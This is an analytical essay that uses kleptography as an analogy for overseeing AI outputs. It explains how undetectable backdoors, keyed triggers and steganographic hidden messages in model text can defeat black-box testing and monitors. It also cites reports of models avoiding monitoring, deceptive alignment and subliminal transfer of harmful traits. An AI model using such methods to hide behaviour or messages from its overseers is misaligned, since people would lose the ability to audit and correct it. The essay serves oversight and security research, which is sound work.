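# Kleptography as an analogy for overseeing AI outputs: where it fits and where it fails

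## What kleptography is and how trained AI models compare with it

Kleptography is the study of cryptographic implementations that secretly leak information to their maker while their outputs look correct. The field began in 1996, when the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung asked what a buyer can learn about a sealed cryptographic device by running it many times and inspecting every output. They found that a maker can build a device that passes every test a buyer could feasibly run and still leaks the buyer's secrets to the maker.

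People who oversee a trained AI model appear to be in much the same position. They send it questions, read the answers, and must decide from those answers whether to rely on it. How similar the two situations are depends on the details of the cryptographic case.

### The sealed device

The question had a political background in the 1990s, when the US government was promoting Clipper and Capstone, tamper-resistant chips that encrypted data and kept a way in for the authorities. Ordinary software raises a milder version of the same worry. Young and Yung's later book chapter *SETUP Attack on Factoring Based Key Generation* points out that someone who installs a commercial program cannot easily tell whether it sends personal information back to the manufacturer. A chip is even harder to inspect because its circuits sit under silicon.

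Encryption keys must be unpredictable, so a device makes them from random numbers, usually by stretching a short random starting value (the seed) into as many digits as it needs. A dishonest maker can fix the seed at the factory and then recompute every key. This method is crude, because a reverse engineer who finds the seed in the device's code can calculate the private keys too, as Infosecurity Magazine's *The Dark Side of Cryptography* explains. *Kleptography*, a set of lecture slides by Yung, adds that tricks of this kind can be visible in the relation between inputs and outputs, and that they weaken security for everybody. Young and Yung asked whether a maker could find a better method.

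Their construction is called SETUP, for Secretly Embedded Trapdoor with Universal Protection, and it uses public-key cryptography against the user. In a public-key system, each person has a public key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and a private key, which is the only key that can unlock it. A SETUP device contains its maker's public key but not the private key, so it can lock information that it can't unlock, and taking the device apart doesn't give anyone a way to unlock it either.

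RSA, the best-known public-key system, shows how this works. An honest RSA device picks two large prime numbers, p and q, at random. It publishes their product, N = p × q, and keeps p secret. The scheme is safe only as long as nobody can recover p and q from N in a feasible time. In Yung's example, N is 2,048 bits long, or about 617 decimal digits.

The dishonest device also publishes a product N of two primes, p and q. It computes p from a random secret value by a fixed rule and encrypts that value with the maker's public key. It then chooses q so that the first half of N is the encrypted value, which is possible because it has many primes to choose from. For example, if p is 67 and the encrypted value is 48, choosing q = 73 gives N = 67 × 73 = 4,891, which begins with 48. An honest device that happened to pick 67 and 73 would publish the same number.

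The maker needs no further contact with the device. It looks up the user's public N, decrypts the leading half, recomputes p and divides N by p to get the other prime. To everyone else, the first half of N looks as random as that of any other RSA key, and the user's messages stay safe from everyone except the maker. The early version had a weakness for the maker because its own key had to fit into half of N, so a 2,048-bit user key was protected by a maker's key of only 1,024 bits. Later versions closed that gap by using elliptic curves, which give shorter ciphertexts.

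Yung sets three goals for such a mechanism. Indistinguishability means that nobody except the maker can tell the device from an honest one using only its inputs and outputs. Exclusivity means that only the maker gets the secret. Forward secrecy means that a reverse engineer who breaks the device open may well learn that it leaks keys, but still cannot read the ones it has already leaked.

So a SETUP is not guaranteed to stay hidden from someone who opens the device. Young and Yung, in *The Prevalence of Kleptographic Attacks on Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems*, grade the mechanisms by who can detect them. Only the maker and an owner who can check against the device's private key can detect a weak SETUP. Even that owner cannot detect a regular SETUP. With a strong SETUP, users who dismantle the device, study its code and put it back into service know that the mechanism exists, but if it acts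 on only some of the keys, they cannot tell which ones.

Comparing the suspect device with an honest one does not help the buyer. Russell, Tang and colleagues (2015) stress in *Cliptography* that crippling attacks remain possible even when the output is indistinguishable from that of a secure "reference implementation". Yung notes that an attacker may also wait until a system has worked for a while, or strike only once in 1,000 times. Even a buyer who could recognise a bad key on sight, and who tested 100 keys from a device that makes bad keys at random, one in 1,000 on average, would find nothing about nine times in ten. Young and Yung conclude that trust should rest on where a device comes from, and that a tamper-resistant case is no substitute.

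The best-known suspected case is Dual EC, a random-number generator that the US standards agency NIST once included in a standard. Many cryptographers think the National Security Agency holds a private key to it. Yung points out that Dual EC's structure follows one of the SETUPs from the 1990s.

### The cryptographic concepts

Cryptographers give "passes every feasible test" an exact meaning, and the theorems about AI models use the same one.

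A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The standard candidate is multiplication of primes. Multiplying 83 by 97 takes a moment with pencil and paper, while finding the two factors of 8,051 takes noticeably longer. The gap widens as the numbers grow. When the primes have hundreds of digits, multiplying them is still instant on a computer, but factoring the product is infeasible. Modern cryptography depends on the assumption that one-way functions exist.

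Indistinguishability is best thought of as a game. A referee secretly tosses a coin and gives a tester either the honest device or the modified one. The tester runs it for a while and then guesses. If D is the tester's procedure, and an output of 1 stands for the guess "modified", then the advantage of D is

|Pr[D outputs 1 on the modified device] − Pr[D outputs 1 on the honest device]|.

The devices are computationally indistinguishable if every feasible procedure has only a negligible advantage in telling them apart. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the length of the key. A coin that lands heads 51% of the time fails this standard when compared with a fair one, because over 100,000 tosses it gives about 1,000 extra heads, while chance rarely shifts a fair coin's count by more than 500. The guarantee covers only feasible procedures, since a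 tester with unlimited time could factor N and detect the backdoor in the RSA device above. It also holds only if the underlying problem really is hard.

A pseudorandom function extends the idea from single numbers to a whole pattern of behaviour. It imitates a truly random function, which a lecture chapter titled *Pseudorandom Functions* recommends picturing as a table that starts out empty. When a new question arrives, the program draws a random answer and writes it in the table, and if the question comes back it gives the same answer again. The answers an observer has already collected don't help predict the answer to a new question. For questions 128 bits long, the full table would have 2^128 rows, too many to store. A pseudorandom function uses a short key s instead. Anyone who has s can quickly compute the answer F_s(x) to any question x, but to anyone without it, the answers are computationally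 indistinguishable from the table's.

Alan Turing ran something like this decades before the theory existed. Bogdanov and Rosen's tutorial, also titled *Pseudorandom Functions*, opens with his description of a small program on a Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict the output for an untried number.

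A digital signature is similarly lopsided, except that everybody can check it. The signer uses a private key to compute a short string for a message, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the string matches the message. A phone relies on this when it installs only updates that carry the manufacturer's valid signature. Someone who dismantles the phone will find the checking rule and the public key but still can't sign an update.

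These tools allow behaviour that depends on a pseudorandom function or a signature check, so that testers without the key cannot predict or provoke it. This can be called keyed behaviour. The usual example in machine learning is a backdoor, a planted departure from normal behaviour that is activated by a particular kind of input, called the trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can use signatures to put a backdoor of this kind into any classifier.

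How much an auditor can find depends on access. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. An auditor with white-box access has the model's full description, including its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. A bank that runs a loan classifier on its own computers has white-box access to it, and a customer who fills in the bank's online form has black-box access at most. A white-box auditor can check everything a black-box auditor can, so it is harder to hide something from an auditor who has the weights, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains.

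### Judging a model by its outputs

In *Loss of Oversight*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute that draws on 25 expert interviews, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues divide AI oversight into auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in operation, and investigating incidents afterwards. In much of this work, someone looks at what a model has produced and decides whether it is acceptable.

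That becomes difficult when the model is better at the task than the person checking its output. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* gives the example of a model that writes code for human judges who cannot tell from reading it whether or how it will run. Developers also use the judges' verdicts to train the model, so if the judges consistently make the same mistake, training rewards output that exploits it.

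Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes as how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system. Several proposals give the judge some help. In one, tested in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), two models argue against each other in front of the judge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such a protocol in production.

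Opinions differ on how well people can oversee AI models today. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that the model performs better and is also better at avoiding monitoring. Taylor, in a personal comment on the *Loss of Oversight* report, calls present oversight "pretty decent". When researchers give a model a hidden goal that it can report on, other researchers can usually find the goal, for instance with white-box techniques. But Taylor suspects that today's conditions are unusually easy and may not last, mainly because models are becoming more capable.

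The weak judge and the buyer of a sealed device are both trying to infer hidden workings from a sample of outputs, but they lack different things. The buyer may understand what a correct RSA key is, and an owner who holds p can confirm that N is the product of two primes. The buyer lacks only the maker's private key. The judge of a strong model may not know what a correct answer would look like. More expertise would solve the judge's problem but not the buyer's. A model could present both problems at once, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

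### The correspondences

The table sets each part of the kleptographic story beside its nearest counterpart in a trained model.

| Part | In kleptography | In a trained model | Does it match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | A sealed chip or program that generates keys | The model, behind an interface or as a file of weights | Mostly |
| Maker | A manufacturer who hides the mechanism on purpose | A dishonest developer, employee or data supplier; or nobody, only the training process | Doubtful |
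| Key | The maker's private key | The secret behind a planted trigger; without a planter, possibly nothing | Doubtful |
| Specification | A public standard that fixes what a correct output is | The developer's intentions and the judges' idea of a good answer | Doubtful |
| Tester | A buyer with black-box access | A user, auditor or judge, sometimes with the weights, often less skilled than the model | Partly |
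| Leaked secret | The user's private key | Confidential input hidden in ordinary text; often nothing leaks at all | Doubtful |

Even the device row needs a qualification, because a model that nobody hardened may reveal more when queried than a cryptographic chip would. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) explains that outsiders can sometimes reconstruct a network's weights from its answers because neural networks are designed to be accurate, while ciphers are designed primarily to withstand probing.

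The closest counterpart to the maker in kleptography is a dishonest AI provider. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a malicious employee who slips a backdoor into the training set and deletes the evidence after training. The client does not know the trigger and has no way to detect the backdoor. But much of the worry about advanced AI concerns models that nobody sabotaged. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares a backdoor with a model that cooperates during training and stops cooperating later, and cautions that its results apply only as far as the analogy holds. With such a model, it is hard to say who the maker is, or whether anyone benefits from the hidden behaviour as Young and Yung's manufacturer does.

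Even when a saboteur exists, there may be no equivalent of the kleptographer's key. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training can pick up the trigger rule from those labels, a defender with the weights and an equal number of labelled examples can also learn it. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it this way. The proof does not cover an attacker who writes the weights directly or tampers with the randomness of training.

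The comparison may be weakest on the specification. A standard defines what counts as a valid RSA key, but no standard defines a sound business plan or a fair summary. Without one, indistinguishability is also less clear, because it requires an honest device to compare with. Two models that honest developers trained on the same data can disagree on many questions, so a difference between a suspect model and a trusted one does not by itself show that anything is wrong.

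*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) describes TrojanStego, the threat model that most closely matches kleptography's leaked secret. An attacker tunes a language model to encode parts of its input in the wording of its output, then publishes the model for anyone to download. If a company uses the model on internal emails, the attacker can recover confidential details from the replies the company sends out. This closely resembles the RSA device, which also leaks secrets through outputs that the victim publishes willingly. But overseers have at least as much reason to worry about a model that writes a subtly wrong safety review, which leaks nothing.

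## Why testing answers cannot find behaviour locked behind a key

Most failures of trained models are unplanned and involve no secret. The model gets a small share of inputs wrong, and a tester who happens to try one of those inputs sees the failure. Elementary probability gives the number of inputs the tester has to try.

### Rare failures without a key

Suppose a model fails on a fraction e of inputs, and a tester tries n inputs at random. Each test misses the failure with probability 1 − e, so all n tests miss it with probability (1 − e)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs about 3/e tests. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, because a 5% chance of missing is one in 20.)

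| Failure rate e | Chance that 10,000 tests miss it | Tests needed for a 95% chance of finding it | Expected failures in a billion random uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 2^128 | 100%, for all practical purposes | 10^39 | Practically none |

A model that fails on one input in a million has a 99% chance of passing a test of 10,000 questions, but will still fail about 1,000 times in its first billion uses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions of queries a day for deployed models.

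Testers can estimate risks too rare to show up in a small test. A language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a prompt that looks harmless may produce a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues measured this probability for each prompt in a small set and found that the highest values rise predictably as the set grows, so they could extrapolate to larger sets. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

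Other methods steer the sampling towards failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes making an unsafe version of a model by adjusting its internal activations, sampling from that version, and correcting for how much likelier it makes each harmful answer. With 500 samples, this method can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would include no harmful answer 95% of the time. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, but keep shifting their effort to half-written answers that seem to be heading for a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) splits a rare event into a chain of likelier steps, much as six one-in-ten chances in a row make one in a million.

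All these methods rely on near misses. If a prompt fails once in 1,000 attempts, a similar prompt may fail more often, and an answer can start to go wrong before it is finished.

The forecasts also assume that the test inputs come from the same source as the inputs in real use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test drives rarely include snow, but whose buyer lives where it snows on nearly every trip. If one test drive in 1,000 includes snow, 100 test drives will usually include none, so a car that can handle snow will have the same test record as one that can't. The tester would then report the same risk for both cars in the snowy region, and that estimate would be badly wrong for one of them.

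Srivastava proves that, for at least one of the cars, the average error is no smaller than (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m, where m is the number of test drives, ε is the share of test drives in snow, δ is the share of snowy drives in use, and L is the extra risk in snow. If the buyer always drives in snow and the bad car always fails in it, the bound for 100 test drives is about 0.23, on a scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (certain failure). But a tester who thinks of snow can easily fix this problem by driving in it.

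### What a key changes

Now suppose that the model misbehaves only on inputs that contain a particular secret string of 128 bits. A tester might think of snow as a trigger, but nobody could think of this string. There are 2^128 candidates, or about 3.4 × 10^38, and a tester who had tried a billion every second since the Big Bang would have covered about a trillionth of them. A close guess gives no clue, because a string with one wrong bit produces the same ordinary answer as a string with every bit wrong.

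Good testers are usually adaptive, meaning they choose each question based on earlier answers, but this doesn't help them find the key. An ordinary answer from the keyed model shows only that the string just tried is not the key. In Twenty Questions, by contrast, each well-chosen question halves the remaining possibilities, so 128 questions would be enough to identify a 128-bit string.

Srivastava proves a general version of this. If a random function scatters the trigger inputs over the whole space, each new question has the same probability ε of being a trigger, however the tester chooses it. The chance of having found a trigger after m questions is at most mε. If ε is 1 in 2^128, the chance after a trillion questions is at most about 3 in 10^27.

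A failure that rare would be harmless if it stayed rare in use, as the last row of the table shows, but it becomes dangerous when somebody can produce triggers on demand. Srivastava describes a model that checks its inputs with a one-way function for which an outsider holds a trapdoor. A tester would practically never come across a trigger, but the trapdoor's owner could put one into every input the model receives after release. The proof also assumes that the tester cannot compute the function the model uses for the check, because a tester who could would be able to build a trigger in one step.

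Digital signatures do not need that assumption. Anyone may know the rule for checking a signature and still be unable to produce one.

### The black-box theorem

Goldwasser and colleagues built their 2022 theorem on this property of signatures. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank can check whether the classifier is accurate on typical customers by testing it on held-back past applications, but this test will not reveal whether the company can sell those customers a service that tells them how to change the last few digits of the requested amount so that the bank always approves the loan.

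In the formal definition, a backdoor is a pair of procedures. The first trains a classifier and returns a secret key, and the second uses the key to change any input very slightly so that the classifier gives the opposite verdict. Undetectability is defined relative to an honest training procedure, which the paper calls Train. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if no feasible tester that can only ask the classifier questions and see its answers has more than a negligible advantage in telling backdoored classifiers from those that Train produces. This is the referee's guessing game from cryptography, with a classifier from Train in place of the honest device.

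The theorem is that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoor of this kind.

The backdoored classifier checks each input for a valid signature. If it finds none, it returns exactly what the original classifier would have returned, so the two can differ only on inputs that carry a valid signature. To tell them apart by querying them, a tester would have to submit such an input. A tester without the signing key would then have forged a signature, and anyone could forge signatures by running the tester and checking its queries for a valid one. If the signature scheme is secure, no feasible procedure can do this, so no feasible tester without the key can tell the classifiers apart by querying them.

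The argument applies to any testing method that is a feasible computation, including adaptive methods, automated ones and those not yet invented. Even a tester who can query the original classifier alongside the suspect one cannot find an input on which they disagree. The argument does not require a yes-or-no output, and *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends this line of work to language models.

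The theorem assumes no more than modern cryptography already does. Cryptographers can build a secure signature scheme from any one-way function, so undetectability is guaranteed as long as any kind of cryptography is possible, according to Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*.

The theorem concerns what a dishonest trainer with full control of the model can do, and gives no reason to think that any particular model contains an undetectable backdoor. The backdoor is also undetectable only to testers who can see nothing but the model's answers. Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026) note in *Backdoors in ML Models* that somebody with the weights could inspect the part of the network that checks signatures.

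A defender can sometimes disarm a backdoor without finding it. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues suggest overwriting the part of the input that could hold a signature with random digits before the classifier sees it. In Quanta Magazine, Or Zamir, one of the theorem's four authors, compared this sort of cleaning to hand sanitiser, which people can use without knowing whether their hands are dirty. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a related method, which adds random noise to the input and averages the answers. It works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's changes, and an attacker who knows the noise level in advance can plan around it. It also works best where small details don't matter. A bank can round a loan request to the nearest hundred, but a lawyer's question to a language model may depend on one word.

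### What a captured trigger is worth

How much it helps the bank to catch one doctored application depends on the kind of secret. If the trigger is a single fixed value, like a password, anyone who has seen it once can reuse it on any other input, as *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* points out. If the trigger is a signature, it is valid only for that application, and seeing it doesn't enable the bank to sign others.

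Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. Their definition compares two attackers who both want to find a slightly altered input that flips the classifier's output. The first has only the model, while the second can also ask the key's owner to alter many inputs of its choice, but may not submit any of those altered inputs as its result. The backdoor is non-replicable if this help improves the second attacker's chances by no more than a negligible amount. The definition has to be comparative because ordinary classifiers often have such inputs, called adversarial examples, and people can find some of them without a key.

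Non-replicability protects the maker in the same way as exclusivity in Yung's account of a SETUP, by preventing customers and rivals from taking over the mechanism. It also limits what the bank can achieve by investigating. The captured application is good evidence, since the bank can submit it alongside the original and see the decision change. But it does not help the bank make further triggers, so the bank cannot use it to test the model more widely.

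After release, the bank receives a working trigger every time the key's owner uses the backdoor. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues describe a check in which the bank alters an incoming application slightly in many random ways and sees whether the verdict changes. If the application was doctored, almost all the altered copies will lack a valid signature, so their verdicts will differ from the original's. As with the noise method, the bank must decide in advance how large the alterations should be, and the attacker can design the backdoor to evade any fixed choice. Still, this test may be feasible after release, whereas before release it is hopeless because the tester has to guess the trigger.

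### Questions that demand a justification

The theorem covers a tester who sends inputs and uses the outputs to choose the next ones, but not an exchange in which the model or its maker must support each answer with something the tester can check.

In an ordinary test, a model passes unless the tester finds a fault, so a tester who learns nothing will pass it. Requiring a justification for every answer reverses this default, because an answer then fails unless whoever supplies it can back it up. The bank could require every verdict to come with a published scoring rule and the calculation that leads from the application to the result. A doctored application would then need a calculation that ends in approval, and a signature hidden in its last digits doesn't provide one.

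Goldwasser and colleagues consider an exchange of this type about training itself, in which the company proves to its client that it ran the agreed training algorithm correctly. The proof would take considerably more work than honest training. It would also have to cover the random numbers the company used, because a dishonest trainer can tamper with those alone. This approach suits a client who knows which algorithm to ask for and lacks only the computers, because a client who is paying for expertise has no agreed algorithm to verify.

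A tester can ask a language model "why?" and get a fluent paragraph back, so it is easy to mistake questioning the model for checking its reasons. If the tester cannot check the paragraph, it is just another output. A keyed model can give the same explanations as the original on every input the tester can find, and the forgery argument applies to explanations as well as answers. Interaction overcomes the limit set by the theorem only where the task has enough structure for a weaker party to check the reasons.

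### Testing against a specification

Cryptographers have worked out in detail what a tester can achieve with a good standard of comparison. In *Generic Semantic Security against a Kleptographic Adversary*, Russell, Tang and colleagues study a trusted tester, called a watchdog, that queries a suspect implementation and compares it with the official specification. They call a design subversion-resistant if, for every attempt at sabotage, either the watchdog has a real chance of detecting it or the saboteur gains practically nothing.

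The watchdog works best on deterministic components, which always return the same output for the same input. If such a component departs from its specification on a fraction δ of inputs from a known source, one comparison on a random input from that source will catch it with probability δ. For a component that is wrong 1% of the time, 300 comparisons give a 95% chance of detection. The arithmetic is the same as for the language model, but here the watchdog can detect a failure without any judgement, by computing the right output and checking whether the component's output matches it.

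Even so, a specification does not enable a watchdog to find behaviour locked behind a key. Russell and colleagues give the example of a component that should return its input unchanged, and does so except on one input that the saboteur has chosen at random. The watchdog can check whether any given output is correct, but it has no feasible way of finding that one input.

The cryptographers' response is to change how people use the device. *Let a Non-barking Watchdog Bite* (Chow, Russell and colleagues, 2019) describes how to do this for encryption. The user draws a random mask, combines it with the message, and has the device encrypt the mask and the masked message separately. Each piece looks random alone, so an attacker who chooses the message can no longer steer the device onto its trigger. The recipient decrypts both pieces and recombines them to recover the message. The watchdog's random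 tests now resemble real use, so a trigger too rare to appear in testing is also too rare to appear in use. The user needs only a trustworthy way to do the masking, which is very simple.

This solution has no obvious equivalent for language models. Encryption still works on a masked message because the recipient can remove the mask afterwards, but a language model can't give a useful answer to a question about a contract once the question has been mixed with random characters.

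Chow and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of watchdog. An offline watchdog tests the implementation once and declares it fit or unfit. An online watchdog reads the full record of the implementation's communications while people use it, including any triggers that occur. Chow and colleagues consider the online kind less practical because it has to collect all the communications and keep running indefinitely. A company that runs a language model on its own servers could keep such records, but it would have no specification to compare them with.

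### Models without a reference version

Kleptography is defined in terms of a specification. *How Perfect Offline Wallets Can Still Leak Bitcoin Private Keys* (2015) restates Young and Yung's definition of a regular SETUP, which begins with a cryptosystem whose specification is public. The altered device must accept the inputs and produce the outputs that this specification allows. A language model has no such specification. Its developer may publish a policy that requires helpful and truthful answers, but a tester cannot compute the right reply from that policy the way a watchdog computes the right output from a cryptosystem's specification.

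The most direct problem is that a tester without a specification may not recognise a failure. The formula (1 − e)^n assumes that every failure in the sample is noticed. If a human judge notices only a fraction r of the failures, the effective failure rate falls from e to r × e. If a model gives a harmful answer to one question in 1,000 and the judge spots one harmful answer in ten, the tester needs about 30,000 questions for a 95% chance of noticing one. A watchdog with a specification would need about 3,000.

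Judges also raise false alarms. If this judge wrongly objects to 1% of good answers, the 30,000 questions will produce about 300 false alarms and three correct objections. If the judge cannot recognise the failure, r is zero and no number of questions will help.

The black-box theorem does not explain why overseers miss ordinary errors, because those errors involve no key. To catch them, overseers need better judges or tasks whose answers a computer can check.

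The missing reference also weakens the phrase "indistinguishable from an honest model". The phrase is precise in the theorem because Train is a definite procedure and the comparison is with the models it produces. "Honest" there means that the trainer followed the procedure without tampering, not that the model tells the truth or behaves well. If Train tends to produce models that flatter their users, a backdoored model that flatters them equally will correctly pass as honest under this definition.

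Outside the theorem, it is often unclear what Train refers to. A customer of an AI company usually doesn't know the full training procedure and couldn't afford to repeat it. The company may have done the final training run only once, so it has no second model to compare with the first.

Ordinary training might produce a model that behaves well in tests and badly later, without anyone sabotaging it. Because that model came out of Train, it is honest in the theorem's sense, so being indistinguishable from an honest model is no evidence that it is safe.

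## Hidden messages in ordinary-looking outputs

A loan classifier with a planted backdoor gives wrong verdicts on a few special inputs. Young and Yung's RSA device instead leaks information through which valid key it publishes, so its output is never wrong. A language model could leak information in the same way, through which of several equally good answers it gives.

Better judges would not solve this problem, because none of the answers is bad. Watching the model after release gives a bank its best chance of catching a doctored application, but it would not help here, because an overseer could read everything the model writes and find nothing to object to.

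### Room for a message

An output can carry a hidden message only if it could have been different. A program that multiplies two numbers has only one correct answer, so it can't signal anything through its answers without making a mistake that a watchdog could catch. A key generator, however, has a vast number of primes to choose from. A language model also has many options, because at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and a sampler draws one at random. How much choice the model has depends on the request. There are countless good answers to a request for a birthday poem, but practically one to a question about the capital of France.

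Entropy measures this freedom in bits. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) defines the empirical entropy of a reply as −log₂ of the probability that the model gives it. A reply with a probability of one in 1,024 has 10 bits, and a reply that the model is certain to give has none. The average over all possible replies is the Shannon entropy. Min-entropy, a stricter measure, is the empirical entropy of the most likely reply.

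Suppose a model gives one stock reply half the time and otherwise picks evenly among a million others. Its Shannon entropy is about 11 bits, but its min-entropy is only 1 bit, because an observer who always guesses the stock reply will be right half the time. The stock reply leaves almost no room for a hidden message, so anyone trying to hide one in this model's replies has to account for it.

### The steganography theorem

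Steganography hides the fact that a message exists, whereas encryption hides only the message's contents. In the standard illustration, which dates from 1983, two prisoners plan an escape by exchanging letters that a warden reads. If the warden notices anything suspicious, both prisoners go into solitary confinement.

*Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) proves that the prisoners can succeed if one-way functions exist, the same assumption behind the black-box theorem on backdoors. The prisoners must share a secret key, and the sender must be able to sample innocent letters that fit the correspondence so far. Those letters must have enough min-entropy.

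In the proof, the warden knows how likely every innocent letter is, knows the hiding method, and even chooses the hidden messages. Without the key, the warden still has only a negligible advantage in telling letters with hidden messages from innocent ones, because the sender picks among innocent letters using a pseudorandom function. To anyone without the key, the function's values look like coin tosses, so the sender's picks look like ordinary random draws.

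In the longer journal version, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford show that one-way functions and the ability to sample are necessary as well as sufficient. They also show that a hidden message cannot be longer than the min-entropy of the text around it, and that a sender who can only draw samples needs about 2^b of them to hide b bits in one block of text. Hiding 10 bits takes about 1,000 samples and hiding 20 bits takes about a million, so long messages have to be split across many small blocks.

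The proof assumes that the sender can sample perfectly. Hopper and colleagues warn that a person may be unable to produce independent innocent letters on demand, and that a real warden would exploit this. A language model removes much of the difficulty because whoever runs it can draw as many samples as they like and see the exact probabilities. In *Meteor*, Kaptchuk, Jois and colleagues (2021) built a steganographic system on several generative models, and its output is provably indistinguishable from the honest model's. *Excuse me, sir?* (Zamir, 2024) shows how to hide an arbitrary message in a language model's reply so that only someone with the key can extract or detect it.

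In these systems, whoever controls the sampler hides the message, and the model only supplies probabilities. The theorems show what a dishonest operator could hide from an overseer, but they do not show that a model would send hidden messages of its own accord.

### A harmless example: undetectable watermarks

A watermark is a hidden message that means only "this model wrote this text". A developer might want one to recognise machine-written essays. Christ and colleagues wanted a watermark that only someone with the key could detect, that would practically never flag text written without the key, and that would not change the text's quality.

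The watermarking method treats text as a string of bits. Suppose the model gives the next bit a 70% chance of being 1. An ordinary sampler draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if u is at most 0.7. The watermarking sampler follows the same rule but computes u by applying a pseudorandom function to the secret key, the position in the text and a label for the reply. To anyone without the key, u looks random, so the bit still appears to have a 70% chance of being 1.

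Without the label, the sampler would use the same values of u for every reply, and a user who asked the same question twice would notice getting the same answer. To create the label, the sampler writes the opening of each reply with truly random numbers until the opening has enough entropy to be practically unique, then uses that opening as the label. The detector can read the label from the text, without needing the question.

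The detector uses the key to recompute every u, then gives each 1 in the text a score of ln(1/u) and each 0 a score of ln(1/(1 − u)). In text written without the key, the bits are independent of u, and the average score is 1. In watermarked text, 1s tend to go with low values of u and 0s with high ones, which raises the average to 1 + 0.69H, where H is the Shannon entropy of the bit.

For 1,000 bits that are each as likely to be 0 as 1, the total is about 1,690 with the watermark and 1,000 without it. The total without the watermark typically varies by only about 32 by chance, so the difference is unmistakable. If the model is 99% sure of every bit, the total is about 1,056 with the watermark and 1,000 without it, which is weak evidence.

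To make false alarms negligible, the detector needs a stronger signal than this. A text of L bits must have empirical entropy of the order of λ√L, where λ is the security parameter, which sets the length of the key. A text four times as long therefore needs only twice as much entropy. The conference version of *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* suggests treating empirical entropy as proportional to length, so a long enough text will usually have enough. More predictable text has to be longer, and if each bit has half as much entropy, the detector needs about four times as many bits.

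The guarantee about quality follows from undetectability. If the watermark made the text worse in any way that a feasible test could measure, that test would distinguish the two models. Christ and colleagues prove that no feasible test can distinguish them, even if the tester chooses each prompt based on earlier replies and also queries the original model. A tester with unlimited time could detect the watermark by trying every possible key.

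An undetectable watermark also can't appear in fixed replies, because any change would show. If a scheme marks replies with at most t bits of empirical entropy, a tester can detect it by asking the same question repeatedly and noticing that the reply frequencies have changed. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with t, so this is feasible for 10 bits but not for 100. The risk that an overseer faces from hidden messages therefore grows as answers become longer and less predictable.

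### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, which looks like hidden communication between models although nobody designed a code. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure and repeats it with open models.

The experimenters give one model, the teacher, an instruction such as "You love cats" and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They throw away any reply that contains anything but numbers and separators. Then they train a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction. Finally they ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

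When the teacher's animal was the wolf, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from a baseline of 8.9% to 50.4% under the student model's default instruction. The data contained numbers and no words, so a human judge who inspected it would have had nothing to flag. Cloud and colleagues also got the effect with code and written reasoning, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). The traits can also be harmful. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports that models can pick up violent tendencies from training data that never refers to violence, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that backdoors can pass from teacher to student.

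Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. The 50.4% figure applied when training and testing both began with that default instruction ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud..."). It fell to about 13% when the test had no such instruction, and rose to 97.9% when training and testing both began with an instruction that called the model ChatGPT. The result also depended on the size of the LoRA adapter, a small add-on that developers train instead of changing all of a model's weights. The effect disappeared when the experimenters trained all the weights. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) got transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, so the adapter cannot be the whole explanation.

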